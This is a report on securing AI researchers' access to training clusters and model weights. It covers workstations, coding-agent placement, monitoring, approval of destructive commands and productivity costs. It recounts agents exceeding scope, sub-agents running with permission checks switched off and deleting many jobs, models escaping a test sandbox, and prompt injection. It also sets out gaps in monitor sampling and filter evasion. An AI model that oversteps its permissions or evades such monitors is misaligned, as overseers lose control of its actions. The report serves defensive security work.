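The second laptop is probably the best choice for a small group that handles weights, because its separation doesn't depend on getting a hypervisor exactly right. A company that already runs virtual desktops could cover more people for less money with thin clients. The split machine suits a company that has engineering resources like Microsoft's and staff who travel.

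Some organizations consider using only a virtual desktop as a PAW, which Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests when physical devices cost too much. ETSI requires a physical device and, in its rules for outside contractors, says that virtualization is "not a secure alternative". ETSI has the better argument, because an employee who opens even a clean hosted workstation from an everyday laptop is still browsing up. The virtual desktop does remove keys and files from the laptop, which improves on direct SSH access, but it shouldn't count as a PAW in an assessment.

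### Who should have one

Most guidance on privileged access workstations (PAWs) concerns administrators. ONE Conference's *Admin Interfaces Under Siege* describes the NCSC's new guidance as help with protecting "high-risk administrative environments". The Australian Signals Directorate recommends dedicated workstations for administrative work. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries, advises limiting the administration of industrial systems to PAWs where possible.

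In its *Security Standard* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions, sorts privileged work into four tiers by how much damage a compromise could do.

| Tier | Example | Required route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Controlling the account that manages all other accounts | PAW |
| 1 | Administering a critical database full of sensitive information | PAW |
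| 2 | Administering one important business application | Jump host |
| 3 | Resetting a user's password | Jump host |

DWP's *Privileged Users Security policy* bases the tier on the importance of the system, not the person's job title. It counts accounts that can modify training data or model weights as privileged, but doesn't assign them a tier. The focus on modification makes sense for a department worried about tampered decisions, but an AI company also has to worry about read-only access to the weights, which is enough to copy them. The policy also allows virtual PAWs, but DWP's standard requires browse-down, so a virtual PAW meets both rules only if staff open it from a device they trust as much as the system they reach through it.

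By DWP's reasoning, a researcher who can open a frontier model's weight files does Tier 1 work, whatever their title. Such access is also high-risk under ETSI's test, which covers privileged access where a compromise would have severe effects or a capable attacker is likely to target the system. ETSI's examples include access that can expose sensitive data. ETSI also recommends wider use of PAWs in organizations that face highly skilled attackers, as leading AI companies expect to.

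The other argument for giving researchers PAWs is that a separate device keeps the everyday laptop out of the session, so malware on the laptop can't wait for an approved session and hijack it.

However, a PAW protects only one route into the cluster. A poisoned Python package on the cluster can read whatever the researcher can read, even if the workstation is clean. By the NCSC's own logic, a cluster that runs unreviewed code from the internet isn't much more trustworthy than a device that browses the web, so giving a researcher a PAW improves security less than giving one to an administrator.

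Researchers constantly need new packages, but they install them on the cluster or on a virtual desktop, so the PAW itself may need only a terminal or a viewer. Web access is a harder problem, because a researcher may look up documentation, papers and error messages dozens of times a day, and each search means moving to another machine or window. A researcher who copies code to a personal laptop to avoid using the PAW makes the company less secure. ETSI warns that people work around a system that doesn't meet their needs, and it requires organizations to consult users during the design.

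Monitoring may also work less well. ETSI expects a PAW's activity to be so limited that anything unusual stands out. That is still true of the programs on a researcher's PAW, but the commands a researcher sends to the cluster vary far more than an administrator's routine tasks.

Both sets of arguments support giving PAWs to people according to what their sessions can do. Administrators of the cluster, its storage and its sign-in system should come first, because one compromised administrator account can expose every researcher's work. People who approve access to weights should come next. If they use everyday laptops to approve requests, an attacker who controls both the researcher's laptop and the approver's may be able to complete a two-party authorization alone. Approvers need little more than one web page, so a PAW would hardly inconvenience them.

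Researchers who can read weight files directly should also use PAWs, but only for that work, and on machines that run reviewed code. They can share workstations. If each researcher needs the weights for four hours a week, one fixed workstation could serve ten people in a 40-hour week with no booking clashes, and perhaps five in practice. A company with 100 such researchers would then need about 20 workstations. Outside evaluators with the same access should use PAWs too. ETSI advises companies to give third parties both a device and an account where possible, and forbids giving them permanent access.

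Researchers who use the weights only through a restricted program, or who work on smaller models, gain less from a PAW. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a middle level, called "specialized", that may suit them. Specialized users can't install their own applications and have no administrator rights on their machines, but they keep office programs and general web access. Such a laptop is harder to infect than an ordinary one, but it still opens email and the web, so the company should limit what its sessions can reach in case an attacker eventually gains control of it.

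## AI coding agents inside a researcher's session

A PAW keeps malware off the machine the researcher types on. It does much less about a coding agent, because the researcher starts the agent on purpose and it runs commands with the researcher's own rights. Such agents now write much of the code at AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The session designs need a second look because they mostly assume that a person is at the keyboard, and an agent can change or delete more files in a minute than a person could check in a day.

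### What an agent inherits

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that acts on the model's output. The program sends the model a task and some files. The model returns a command or an edit, and the program carries it out and sends the result back to the model for the next step. The model usually runs on a separate service. The program and its commands run wherever the researcher starts the program, normally under the researcher's account.

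An agent started on a login node can read every file the researcher can read, use any token in the home folder, and submit or cancel the researcher's jobs. It also gets the researcher's temporary rights. If a colleague has approved four hours of access to a weights folder, an agent in the same session has that access too. Google warns in its security guidance that agents increase the risk of leaking confidential data because they may receive a user's privileged access.

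Companies accept this because the agents are useful. Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected a year earlier. Anthropic believes better training and safeguards have made a failure less likely, but the damage a failure could do keeps growing with the access.

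Agents also give attackers a new way in, which security researchers call prompt injection. An agent may treat text it reads as instructions, so someone who can place text in a code repository, a dataset or a web page can try to redirect it. The attacker doesn't need to run any code on the company's machines, so an allowlist or a health check won't detect the attack.

Many agents ask the user before they run a command. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, according to jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the May post. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But someone who has approved 50 requests in a morning cannot be relied on to catch a harmful one. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic concluded that prompts and training are not enough and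 that agents also need hard limits on files, network and execution.

Agents rarely fail on any single step, but they take many steps. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found agents passing extra permissions to sub-agents (agents that another agent starts) at a rate below 0.01%. A company whose agents produce a million responses a day could see up to 100 such cases. In a survey by the analyst firm EMA, 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That figure doesn't measure how serious the lapses were.

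### Three places to run an agent

The laptop is the most convenient place to run the agent, because the agent can use the researcher's browser, documents and test tools there and needs no setup on the cluster. It works on local files and runs commands on the cluster through the researcher's SSH connection. This gives it access to both the laptop's files and the cluster's, which the session designs try to keep apart. A hostile instruction in a downloaded paper can lead the agent to read training code on the cluster and post it to a website from the laptop. A malicious package that the agent installs locally can copy the laptop's keys and tokens, as the poisoned TanStack packages tried to do at OpenAI. Malware already on the laptop can edit the agent's saved instructions so that the agent later acts on them.

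In the second placement, the agent runs inside the remote workspace under the researcher's identity. It can't directly access the laptop's documents and browser, although a remote editor's connection back to the laptop can restore that access, as can running the agent as an editor extension. On the cluster, the agent can still access everything the researcher can, including other projects and any stored GitHub token. A malicious package gains the same access. Malware on the laptop could already type commands into the session, but now it can also give the agent a long task that continues after the laptop disconnects. This placement is only slightly less convenient for the researcher, mainly because the agent loses access to local files.

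Running the agent in a separate container, under its own identity with limited permissions, gives it access to one project's code and a small allowance of accelerator time without exposing the researcher's access tokens. A hostile instruction or malicious package can still damage the working copy, waste the allowance and leak the container's contents through any open connection, but it can't directly reach the researcher's other projects. The SL5 draft's confined machines for AI-run experiments use a similar design.

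The container doesn't protect the researcher's own session from malware on the laptop, which can bypass the agent and still use that session. Harmful code can also leave the container when the researcher accepts the agent's proposed change after a quick look, and the code then runs with the researcher's full rights. Someone has to review the change before it runs anywhere more sensitive, and when agents produce most of the code, that review may take up much of the time they save.

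| Placement | What a compromised laptop adds | What a malicious package can reach | What a hostile instruction can reach | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the laptop, connected to the cluster | Control of the agent, its instructions and its local records | Laptop files and tokens; the cluster through an open connection | Both the laptop and the cluster | Almost none, but work stops when the laptop sleeps |
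| In the workspace, as the researcher | An agent that can go on working after the laptop disconnects | Everything the researcher can reach on the cluster | The same | Local files and tools |
| In a container, with its own identity | Tasks for the agent, within the container's limits | One project's files and the agent's allowance | The same | Setup, requests for more access, and review before code moves out |

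Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container. A virtual machine is therefore safer than an ordinary container for agents that run unattended near sensitive data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and that Anthropic then moved its riskier cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. Unit 42 recommends giving containers as few privileges as possible and restricting their network access and the requests they may make to the operating system. It considers no single measure sufficient.

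A reasonable policy is to run any unattended agent in the container. Running an agent in the workspace is acceptable for short, supervised edits on projects where the researcher has no access to weights. Agents on the laptop should have no connection to the cluster.

### The deleted jobs at Anthropic

Section 5.2.5 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concerns an agent that ran with too much freedom on one of the company's own clusters. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's AI use, and its automated monitoring didn't cover it. Old instructions made the agent start sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring didn't cover those either. Anthropic discovered the sub-agents because one of them deleted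 a large number of jobs.

Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. This kind of monitoring reviews activity afterward, and a delete command takes seconds, so monitoring would not have prevented the deletion. It might have revealed earlier that agents were running without checks, and it would have helped Anthropic tell a mistaken command from a deliberate one and find out what else the agents had done on the cluster.

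The permissions probably mattered more. ai.rud.is points out that the sub-agents started without checks because nobody had revisited the old instructions. Neither that account nor thezvi's in *Anthropic Risk Report* says whose credentials the agents used. But if Anthropic's explanation is right, the credentials allowed the agent to delete jobs it hadn't started. Schedulers don't necessarily prevent this. Slurm lets ordinary users cancel only their own jobs, but an agent that shares a researcher's account can cancel the researcher's jobs too. On Kubernetes, permission to delete jobs typically covers every job in a namespace (a named section of the cluster). If the agent had used a separate account or namespace, the same mistaken command would probably have produced an error message.

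Anthropic has since added controls that, according to ai.rud.is, would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping their permission checks. The company's monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive clusters, as thezvi reports.

The August 31 statement is about different incidents, in which Claude models got into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and doesn't mention the deleted jobs. Some of its measures would still help. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which comes closest to addressing the cause of the deletion. Since April, it has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set its clusters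 to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded its records of activity on individual machines. The statement lists no new rule about whose jobs an agent may delete.

### Separate agent identities

Each agent should have its own account, linked to the researcher who started it. The security team can then tell the two apart in the logs and shut down the agent without locking out the researcher. The account's credentials should expire when the task ends. A sub-agent should receive no permission its parent lacks. The service that issues the credentials should enforce this limit rather than rely on the agent's instructions, which may be out of date.

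Standards for this are at an early stage. In February 2026, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative that prioritizes identity, authorization and security, according to *Agents of Chaos*, a set of case studies of AI agents. Companies don't have to wait for the standards, since schedulers, storage systems and code-hosting services already support separate accounts for software.

An assessor can test the separation from inside the agent's container by trying to cancel a harmless job that belongs to the researcher, open another project's folder and push a change directly to the main branch of the code. All three attempts should fail.

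### Approval for destructive commands

An agent should be free to delete its own temporary files and cancel its own jobs. It should need approval to cancel anyone else's job, overwrite a checkpoint, delete shared data or change permissions. A researcher who sees only these requests may get a few a week instead of dozens a day, and has time to read them.

The scheduler and the storage system should enforce the rule. A check inside the agent program fails when someone starts the program with its checks off, as happened at Anthropic. An agent can also get around filters that look for dangerous words in a command by writing a script that does the same thing under another name. The approval request should list the exact jobs or files, since a researcher who might have accepted "clean up old jobs" will notice "delete 412 jobs belonging to six people". The request should appear in a separate window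 that the agent can't control, and the researcher should approve it by touching a security key.

Backups reduce the harm when approval fails. Storage snapshots can restore deleted files, and a scheduler can resubmit deleted jobs, but the jobs lose any work done since their last checkpoint. If a job on 1,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint once an hour, an unplanned deletion wastes about 500 GPU-hours on average.

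### Logging at the workspace

The company should record agent activity in the workspace and the model service rather than on the laptop, where a log is easy to lose and malware with the researcher's rights can falsify it. The workspace can record which programs ran, which files they opened and under which identity. The model service can record each request and the command the model returned. Both should send their records straight to the separate system that holds the cluster's other logs. If the workspace records show an agent program running but the service has no matching requests, someone may be using an unapproved model.

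The model service can also reject any request that lacks a registered agent identity. This closes the gap in the Anthropic incident better than a policy telling employees to turn on logging.

Isolating an agent can make its activity harder to log. Anthropic found that running an agent in a virtual machine hid its activity from the host's security software, according to AI Beat (2026). The virtual machine therefore needs its own recorder and should start only if that recorder is working.

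A lab that records every action its coding agents take may review only some of them. At Anthropic, an automated monitor reviewed 25% of the impactful actions taken by common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tools, and people read roughly 50 cases a week, according to ai.rud.is. If the monitor picks actions independently at random, a single harmful action has a 75% chance of escaping review at the higher rate. The chance that ten harmful actions all escape is about 6% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one. Sampling can therefore find an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but it will probably miss a single harmful command.

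A monitor can only prevent a destructive command if it acts before the command runs. For its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks an attempt to escape the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. A cluster could use a similar monitor for destructive commands. The agent's logs also need strong protection because they contain code, results and the researcher's reasoning, which together may describe a training method better than the code alone.

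### A model service inside the protected network

An agent in a container with no internet access still has to reach a model. Anthropic recommends that outside organizations testing its models allow a single connection, to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside the container. A small gateway can receive the agent's request, add the key and forward it, so a hijacked agent has no key to steal. Anthropic also asks testers to check the network settings before every evaluation, because its July incidents began with an internet connection left open by mistake.

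If the model runs at an outside vendor, every request carries code out of the cluster. An attacker might also misuse the approved connection. AI Beat reports that Anthropic's engineers had assumed approved web addresses were safe to read from, but agents found ways to write to them. The gateway should therefore accept only model requests and replace any key the agent supplies, so that an agent following a hostile instruction can't send data to an attacker's account with the same vendor.

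A model service inside the protected network avoids most of this. A company that trains its own models can offer them to agents through the restricted program that researchers already use, and other organizations can run a model whose weights are public. The service can also work under an egress limit on the machines that hold the weights, because an agent sends far more text to the model than it gets back. A request with 100,000 tokens of code is roughly 400 kilobytes, but it is incoming traffic, so it doesn't count toward the limit. A 500-token reply is about 2 kilobytes, so the cap of 63 kilobytes a second from the earlier example would allow about 30 replies a second. That is enough for a small team's agents, but a company with thousands of agents would need a higher cap, which would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

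## What each design costs researchers

Every control described so far delays researchers, by anything from a fraction of a second per keystroke to a day for a new package. These delays have different causes and remedies, so a company that knows only that researchers find the cluster slow may buy faster virtual desktops when the problem is the approval queue.

### Six kinds of friction

A company can measure each kind of friction separately, and should do so before it changes anything, so that it has a baseline.

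| Friction | How to measure it | Where it is usually worst |
|---|---|---|
| Typing delay | Time from a key press to the letter on the screen, at each office and at home | Virtual desktops, and plain SSH over long distances |
| Time to the first running line | Time from the start of sign-in to the first output of a short test script | Notebooks and workspaces that wait for an accelerator |
| Repeated sign-ins | Prompts and security key touches per person per day | Designs with several gateways, each with its own session |
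| Waits for packages and approvals | Time from request to use, for the typical request and the slowest tenth | Environments without internet access |
| Lost tools | Programs that researchers used before and can't use now | Privileged access workstations |
| No offline work | Hours per month without a usable connection | Virtual desktops and thin clients |

Meta (2024) tracks something close to the second measure, called time to first batch, which is how long an engineer waits before a new training job starts processing data. This includes checking the job's settings, preparing data and queueing for machines, and Meta reports cutting it by up to 40% with changes it tested using an internal tool. None of these three waits comes from a security control. A company that wants to know how much its access design delays researchers should therefore record queueing time separately, because a researcher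 on plain SSH waits in the same queue.

If a sign-in takes 30 seconds, cutting JupyterHub's cookie lifetime from 14 days to 12 hours adds about half a minute to each researcher's day. RAND's SL2 rule adds more. With a 60-second limit, four hours of work on the weights could require 240 touches of the security key. At two seconds each, the touches would take eight minutes, and each one would also interrupt the researcher's train of thought.

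For work without a connection, such as on a plane, Coder suggests running a slower copy of the environment on the laptop and syncing the files afterward. This puts code on the laptop, which some companies want to prevent. On a protected project, it is simpler to accept that nobody works offline, though batch jobs on the cluster keep running.

### Where typing delay comes from

Even a local editor takes time to show a typed letter, because the keyboard, operating system, editor and monitor each add a small delay. *Effects of Text Input Latency on Performance and Task Load* (Schmid, Bierschneider and colleagues, 2023) measured an average total of 20 milliseconds on a desktop computer with a fast keyboard and monitor.

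A remote or browser-based editor adds almost no delay to editing text, because the laptop displays each change before sending it to the cluster. Researchers notice the network delay when they save, search the project or type in the editor's terminal.

In a plain SSH terminal, a typed letter appears only after the keystroke travels to the cluster, a program there computes what to display, and the result travels back.

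A virtual desktop needs the same round trip, plus time to capture and compress the image on the server and decode it on the laptop. *Impact of Network and Host Characteristics on the Keystroke Pattern* (2020) cites earlier research that identified network delay and the overhead of sharing a server among virtual machines as the main influences on remote displays. An overloaded server can therefore make a desktop sluggish even for someone in the next building.

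The table gives rough delays in milliseconds, assuming 20 for the researcher's own equipment and 40 for capturing, encoding and decoding the screen.

| Session | Nearby cluster (10 ms round trip) | Across a continent (70 ms) | Boston to Singapore (270 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote or browser-based editor | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plain SSH terminal | 30 | 90 | 290 |
| Virtual desktop | 70 | 130 | 330 |

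A faster internet plan does little to reduce these delays, which come mostly from distance. Tolia, Andersen and Satyanarayanan (2006), in *Quantifying interactive user experience on thin clients*, also concluded that latency is a greater problem than bandwidth, although they replayed recorded sessions instead of testing people.

One remedy is to put the virtual desktop near the researcher instead of near the cluster. The screen image then travels a short distance, and a remote editor on the desktop connects to the distant cluster without slowing the typing. The SSH keys still stay off the laptop. However, the company has to protect a desktop server in each region, and the code now travels to that server.

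### What delay does to people's work

Schmid, Bierschneider and colleagues ran what they believe was the first controlled study of typing delay on a physical keyboard. They had 31 people, mostly computer science students, copy and correct short German texts, once with a delay of 20 milliseconds and once with 200.

Participants copied text almost as fast with the long delay (303 milliseconds per character) as with the short one (291 milliseconds), and the difference was small enough to be chance. They made no more mistakes with the long delay, but they reported more effort and frustration.

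In the correction task, participants used the keyboard to find and delete 15 highlighted characters. This took 38.9 seconds with the short delay and about 20% longer, 46.5 seconds, with the long one. Schmid and colleagues explain that people can copy a text without looking at the screen, but when they move a cursor they have to see where it is before they press the next key. Some participants held down an arrow key and overshot.

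Programming is probably closer to the correction task, since people spend much of their time moving around existing code. But the study doesn't show what happens with delays of 70 or 130 milliseconds, which many virtual desktops would have, or after a week of practice. Participants said they adapted quickly. Those who noticed the delay tended to be faster typists, so a company that tests a virtual desktop on a few volunteers should include some of its fastest typists.

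Delay also varies from moment to moment. In *Effects of Small Latency Variations in 2D Target Selection Tasks* (Schmid, Röhr and colleagues, 2026), 32 people clicked on targets with an added delay of 50 or 150 milliseconds, which was either constant or varied by up to 50 milliseconds in each direction. The variation slowed people slightly when the targets stood still and had no significant effect when the targets moved. Larger variations are worse. In an earlier experiment that the paper reviews, with response times between 300 and 3,000 milliseconds, people finished sooner when the delay was steady, even though it was longer on average.

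Poor home connections can produce swings of that size. Dell Technologies' *End-user latency* reports virtual desktop delays well below 500 milliseconds on ordinary to good networks, but occasional delays of more than two seconds on worse ones. A company should therefore look at the longest delays its remote workers experience as well as the average.

### Hiding the delay in a terminal

Mosh, a remote terminal program, can hide much of the delay of plain SSH. It keeps a copy of the screen on the laptop and predicts what each keystroke will do. It groups these predictions, and when the server confirms one, Mosh displays the rest of its group immediately. On slow connections, it underlines letters the server has yet to confirm.

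Winstein and Balakrishnan (2012) compared Mosh with SSH by replaying recordings of six people's real sessions, which contained 9,986 keystrokes over about 40 hours. Over a 3G mobile connection with a round trip of about half a second, the median response time was 503 milliseconds with SSH and under 5 milliseconds with Mosh. Over a wired connection between the Boston area and Singapore, the medians were 273 milliseconds and under 5 milliseconds.

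These medians overstate Mosh's speed, because it could show only about 70% of keystrokes immediately. The rest took about as long as with SSH, so the mean delay on the 3G connection was 173 milliseconds. Mosh displayed a wrong prediction for 0.9% of keystrokes and corrected each within one round trip.

Most of the keystrokes that Mosh couldn't predict were used to navigate a program or document rather than to add text. The typing study suggests that delay hurts most during navigation, so Mosh helps less with editing code than its median delays imply.

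Mosh also complicates access control. It signs in over SSH, then closes that connection and connects directly to the server through a different network port. A bastion that forwards only SSH, like Isambard's, would block it. If the company opens a route for Mosh, the session no longer passes through the bastion, so closing the researcher's SSH connection at the bastion doesn't end the session. A remote editor is usually an easier fix for typing lag, provided the company accepts its risks to the laptop.

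### What companies report about remote workspaces

Several software companies have moved their engineers from laptops to remote workspaces and described the results. The payments company Stripe has one of the fastest systems. According to Stripe's *Minions*, a February 2026 post, most human-written code at Stripe comes from editors connected over SSH to remote machines called devboxes. Stripe aims to have a new devbox ready within 10 seconds, so it keeps a pool of running machines with the code already copied and the build tools warmed up. Many engineers use a separate devbox for each task.

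Without such a pool, people wait longer. Coder's *Day 4* (2025), which announced a similar feature, acknowledges that developers often wait minutes for a workspace, especially one with GPUs. In a Coder survey, only 7% of organizations could create a development environment in under an hour, and 21% took more than two days. Coder sells a product meant to reduce these delays, which is a reason to treat its survey with some caution.

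A pool like Stripe's would be expensive for an AI company if each workspace included accelerators. Five idle machines with four GPUs each would use up 480 GPU-hours a day. Modal (2025), a cloud provider that sells hosted notebooks, says the usual practice is to run a Jupyter server on a large, expensive machine that has to stay on. It is cheaper to keep ordinary machines ready for editing and attach accelerators only when the researcher runs something, but the researcher may then have to queue for them.

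The chat company Discord moved all its backend development to Coder workspaces, which engineers reach through VS Code's remote extension, and set a deadline for them to stop doing this work on their MacBooks. Some engineers then complained of slow and dropped connections. Discord had no good tools for diagnosing these problems until after the move, and says it should have built them earlier. The complaints stopped after it switched from containers to virtual machines and adopted a newer version of Coder's networking software.

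Uber began its remote workspace project after its code had spread across thousands of repositories, according to Uber's *Devpod* (2022). By November 2022, more than 60% of its software engineers used the workspaces. Slack started a similar project in 2021 so that engineers wouldn't have to set up its software on their laptops. *Remote Development at Slack*, DX's interview with the project's leader, calls the result a "dramatically better experience".

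The teams that built these systems wrote most of the accounts of them, and companies that tried remote workspaces and gave up have less reason to publish. In a 2026 opinion piece, ramimac argues that only a small group of software companies used such workspaces until coding agents made them more attractive.

An AI company also faces a different comparison, because these engineers moved from laptops to remote machines, while AI researchers already run their code remotely. The accounts of Stripe and Discord support remote editors over SSH, but they provide no evidence that engineers would be as happy with a virtual desktop or a second device.

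### What ten minutes a day costs

If a new design takes 10 minutes a day from each of 200 researchers, they lose about 7,300 hours over 220 working days. A full-time employee working eight hours a day works 1,760 hours in that time, so the company loses the work of roughly four people.

This counts only the time spent waiting. If a delay breaks someone's concentration, they also need time to refocus. The table shows how much the result depends on this recovery time. The recovery times are assumptions, and a company should replace them with its own estimates.

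| What happens each day | Effect per researcher | Effect per year | Full-time people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 10-minute wait, with no further effect | 10 minutes lost | 7,300 hours lost | 4 lost |
| Two 5-minute waits, each with 10 minutes to recover | 30 minutes lost | 22,000 hours lost | 12.5 lost |
| Ten 1-minute waits, each with 5 minutes to recover | 60 minutes lost | 44,000 hours lost | 25 lost |
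| 10 minutes of waiting, but 12 minutes saved on builds | 2 minutes gained | 1,500 hours gained | Almost 1 gained |

The waiting time is the same in every row, but the loss rises to 25 people when the delays are frequent enough to keep breaking concentration. Reducing the number of interruptions may therefore help more than shortening each one. For example, a researcher could request a fixed period of access to the weights the afternoon before, instead of stopping work to wait for a colleague.

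Typing delay probably accounts for little of the lost time. In the correction task, the longer delay added about half a second to each correction. A researcher would have to make nearly 1,200 corrections a day to lose 10 minutes, and coding agents now do much of the typing. The frustration may still matter because it gives people a reason to avoid the system.

The last row of the table is based on Uber's experience that remote machines complete complex builds up to 2.5 times as fast as laptops. At best, a 10-minute build then takes four minutes, so a researcher who runs two a day saves 12 minutes. An AI company would save this time only on work that now runs on laptops.

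Ready-made environments also save time when a laptop is lost or broken. If 10 of the 200 researchers need a new laptop each year, and each is working again after an hour instead of two days, the company saves 150 hours a year. That is small next to 7,300 hours, so security is the better reason to value easy replacement. Staff are more likely to report a suspicious laptop promptly, and the security team is more likely to wipe it, if the owner will lose only an hour of work.

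The estimate can also justify spending on better tools. If two full-time engineers halved the 10-minute loss, they would save researchers at least as many hours as they worked. Depending on the measurements, they might keep workspaces ready, speed up the package mirror or remove sign-ins that add no security.

### When researchers work around the rules

The arithmetic assumes that researchers put up with the delay. Some will work around the control instead, as the designers of the Turing Institute's research environments expected, and the company then pays for the control without getting its full protection.

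A researcher who dislikes the bastion can open an editor tunnel with a personal GitHub account. One who finds the approved coding agent too limited may paste code into a personal chatbot account, and one about to take a long flight may copy a project folder to the laptop. None of them means any harm, but each puts code or access outside the company's controls.

Delays can change where code is stored. Many of Discord's engineers preferred to do frontend work, the part of the product that users see, on their own laptops, because sending large files over the network slowed every rebuild. Discord allowed this, but some code then had to be on both the laptop and the remote machine. At an AI company that wanted to keep its code off laptops, the same preference would undo much of the design's benefit.

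Exceptions can create more risk than their number suggests. Suppose 10 of the 200 researchers (5%) keep direct SSH access because the virtual desktop is too slow for them, and a poisoned package infects 20 laptops at random. The chance that at least one infected laptop has direct access is about 66%. It is higher if these 10 researchers try more new packages than their colleagues.

Each exception should have an owner, a reason and an end date. Security teams can treat repeated requests for the same exception as a sign of a fault in the design. If 15 people ask for SSH access because pasting is blocked, fixing the clipboard rule is safer than approving or refusing each request. A fall in complaints isn't reliable evidence that the design is working, because researchers also stop complaining when they find a workaround. The company should check it against network logs and anonymous surveys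 of researchers.

### The dispute over speed

People who have worked in AI and in secure software development disagree about how much delay a leading AI company can accept. Reuters reported in November 2026 that OpenAI staff had warned about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. In the story, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken their concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

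One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's shared code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Hacktron's researchers had reached that repository in July through one employee's account. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources.

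Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". On this view, better tools would help only if they barely slowed work down, because a company that slows down loses to faster competitors.

The opposite view comes from a developer who worked on an air-gapped network for about six years and describes how the Israeli military kept secrets on one. The developer agrees that working this way is annoying and less productive, but considers it workable. The developer wants AI companies to protect their research ideas this way as well as their weights, and to start now, while they can still let people work from home as they try alternatives such as a secure office near where they live. If a company waits for a crisis, the developer argues, it will ban working from home because its security staff will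 be too busy to experiment.

Developers on an isolated network can't use outside coding agents unless the vendor agrees to install them there. AI companies can run their own models inside the network, but they may need to replace many other tools.

DePue's argument explains how companies behave better than it proves that they have no choice. Stripe's engineers get a devbox in seconds, and because devboxes have no access to real user data or production services and can't freely connect to the internet, agents can work in them without asking permission for each step. Isolation increased speed there. But Stripe's engineers can still read the company's source code from their devboxes, so the example is weak evidence of how hiding research from most of a company's staff would affect researchers' work. The developer's experience is closer to that problem, but a military unit can order people to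 accept the rules and doesn't lose them to a nearby competitor.

Neither side offers a measurement of research output before and after a company tightened access. OpenAI has reported "great cost and delays" from its recent isolation work, but it gave no figures and did not separate the effect on researchers' sessions from the engineering needed to build the isolation. No one has shown how many thefts such restrictions prevented, either. That is harder to measure because a company may never learn of a theft that succeeded.

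A large company could measure how much a new design hinders its researchers by moving teams to it in random order over several months. It could compare teams that had moved with those still waiting on how many experiments they completed, how long they took to get a first line of code running, and how many exceptions they requested. Counting lines of code or proposed changes would be less useful, because agents can produce more of both while research slows down.

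## Choosing and checking a design: a worked example

This example uses an invented laboratory that trains AI models on its own cluster. It has 200 researchers, and 20 of them sometimes need the weight files of its strongest model. Fifteen infrastructure administrators run the cluster, and 12 outside evaluators test models before release. Everyone connects over SSH from an ordinary laptop, and all 200 researchers can read the folder that holds the weights. The laboratory wants to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and dishonest employees, which roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3.

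No published standard specifies which design the organization should choose. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that AI data centers have no established security standards or best practices of their own. NVIDIA publishes 22 security requirements for AI clouds, which deal mainly with administrators, networks and hardware. For example, every administrative interface must have multifactor sign-in. But the list doesn't mention clipboards, downloads or the length of a researcher's session, so a cloud provider could meet all 22 requirements while malware on a laptop copies files out. The limits and deadlines in this example are therefore judgments, and another organization should adjust them to its own risks.

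### Sorting the work by what it touches

The laboratory first sorts sessions by type of work, because one researcher may need different sessions on different days. In ordinary research, staff use the laboratory's code, private data and smaller models. In weight work, they open the files of the strongest model. In evaluation, they send that model questions and study the answers. In administration, they change the cluster itself, which can expose everything else.

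Arenas and colleagues recommend classifying a piece of work, including its planned analysis and results, rather than each dataset alone. Suppose a researcher wants to collect two million answers from the strongest model and train a small model on them. The small model may learn much of what the strongest one can do, even though no single answer is secret and the researcher never opens a weight file. Outsiders copy models through their public interfaces in the same way. The laboratory therefore keeps both the answers and the small model with the protected weights.

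The people who classify the work have different incentives. Arenas and colleagues observe that a dataset's owner is little affected by the productivity lost when rules are too strict, while researchers bear little of the risk when rules are too loose. At the laboratory, the project lead and a security engineer each classify a project separately, and a researcher from another team reviews the result. If they can't agree, the stricter class applies. If the plan changes, the project must be classified again.

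### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that malware stays on the researcher's everyday laptop and runs with the researcher's rights. It also assumes common settings, with no limit on outgoing data. For the virtual desktop, the server blocks file channels and internet access.

| Design | Stored secrets on the everyday laptop | Live-session misuse | Bulk copying | Risk to the laptop from the cluster | New component to trust | Cost to the researcher |
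|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSH terminal | High: key and certificate | High | High | Low | Bastion | Medium: typing delay and fewer tools |
| Remote editor over SSH | High: key and certificate | High | High | High | The editor's server program and extensions | Low |
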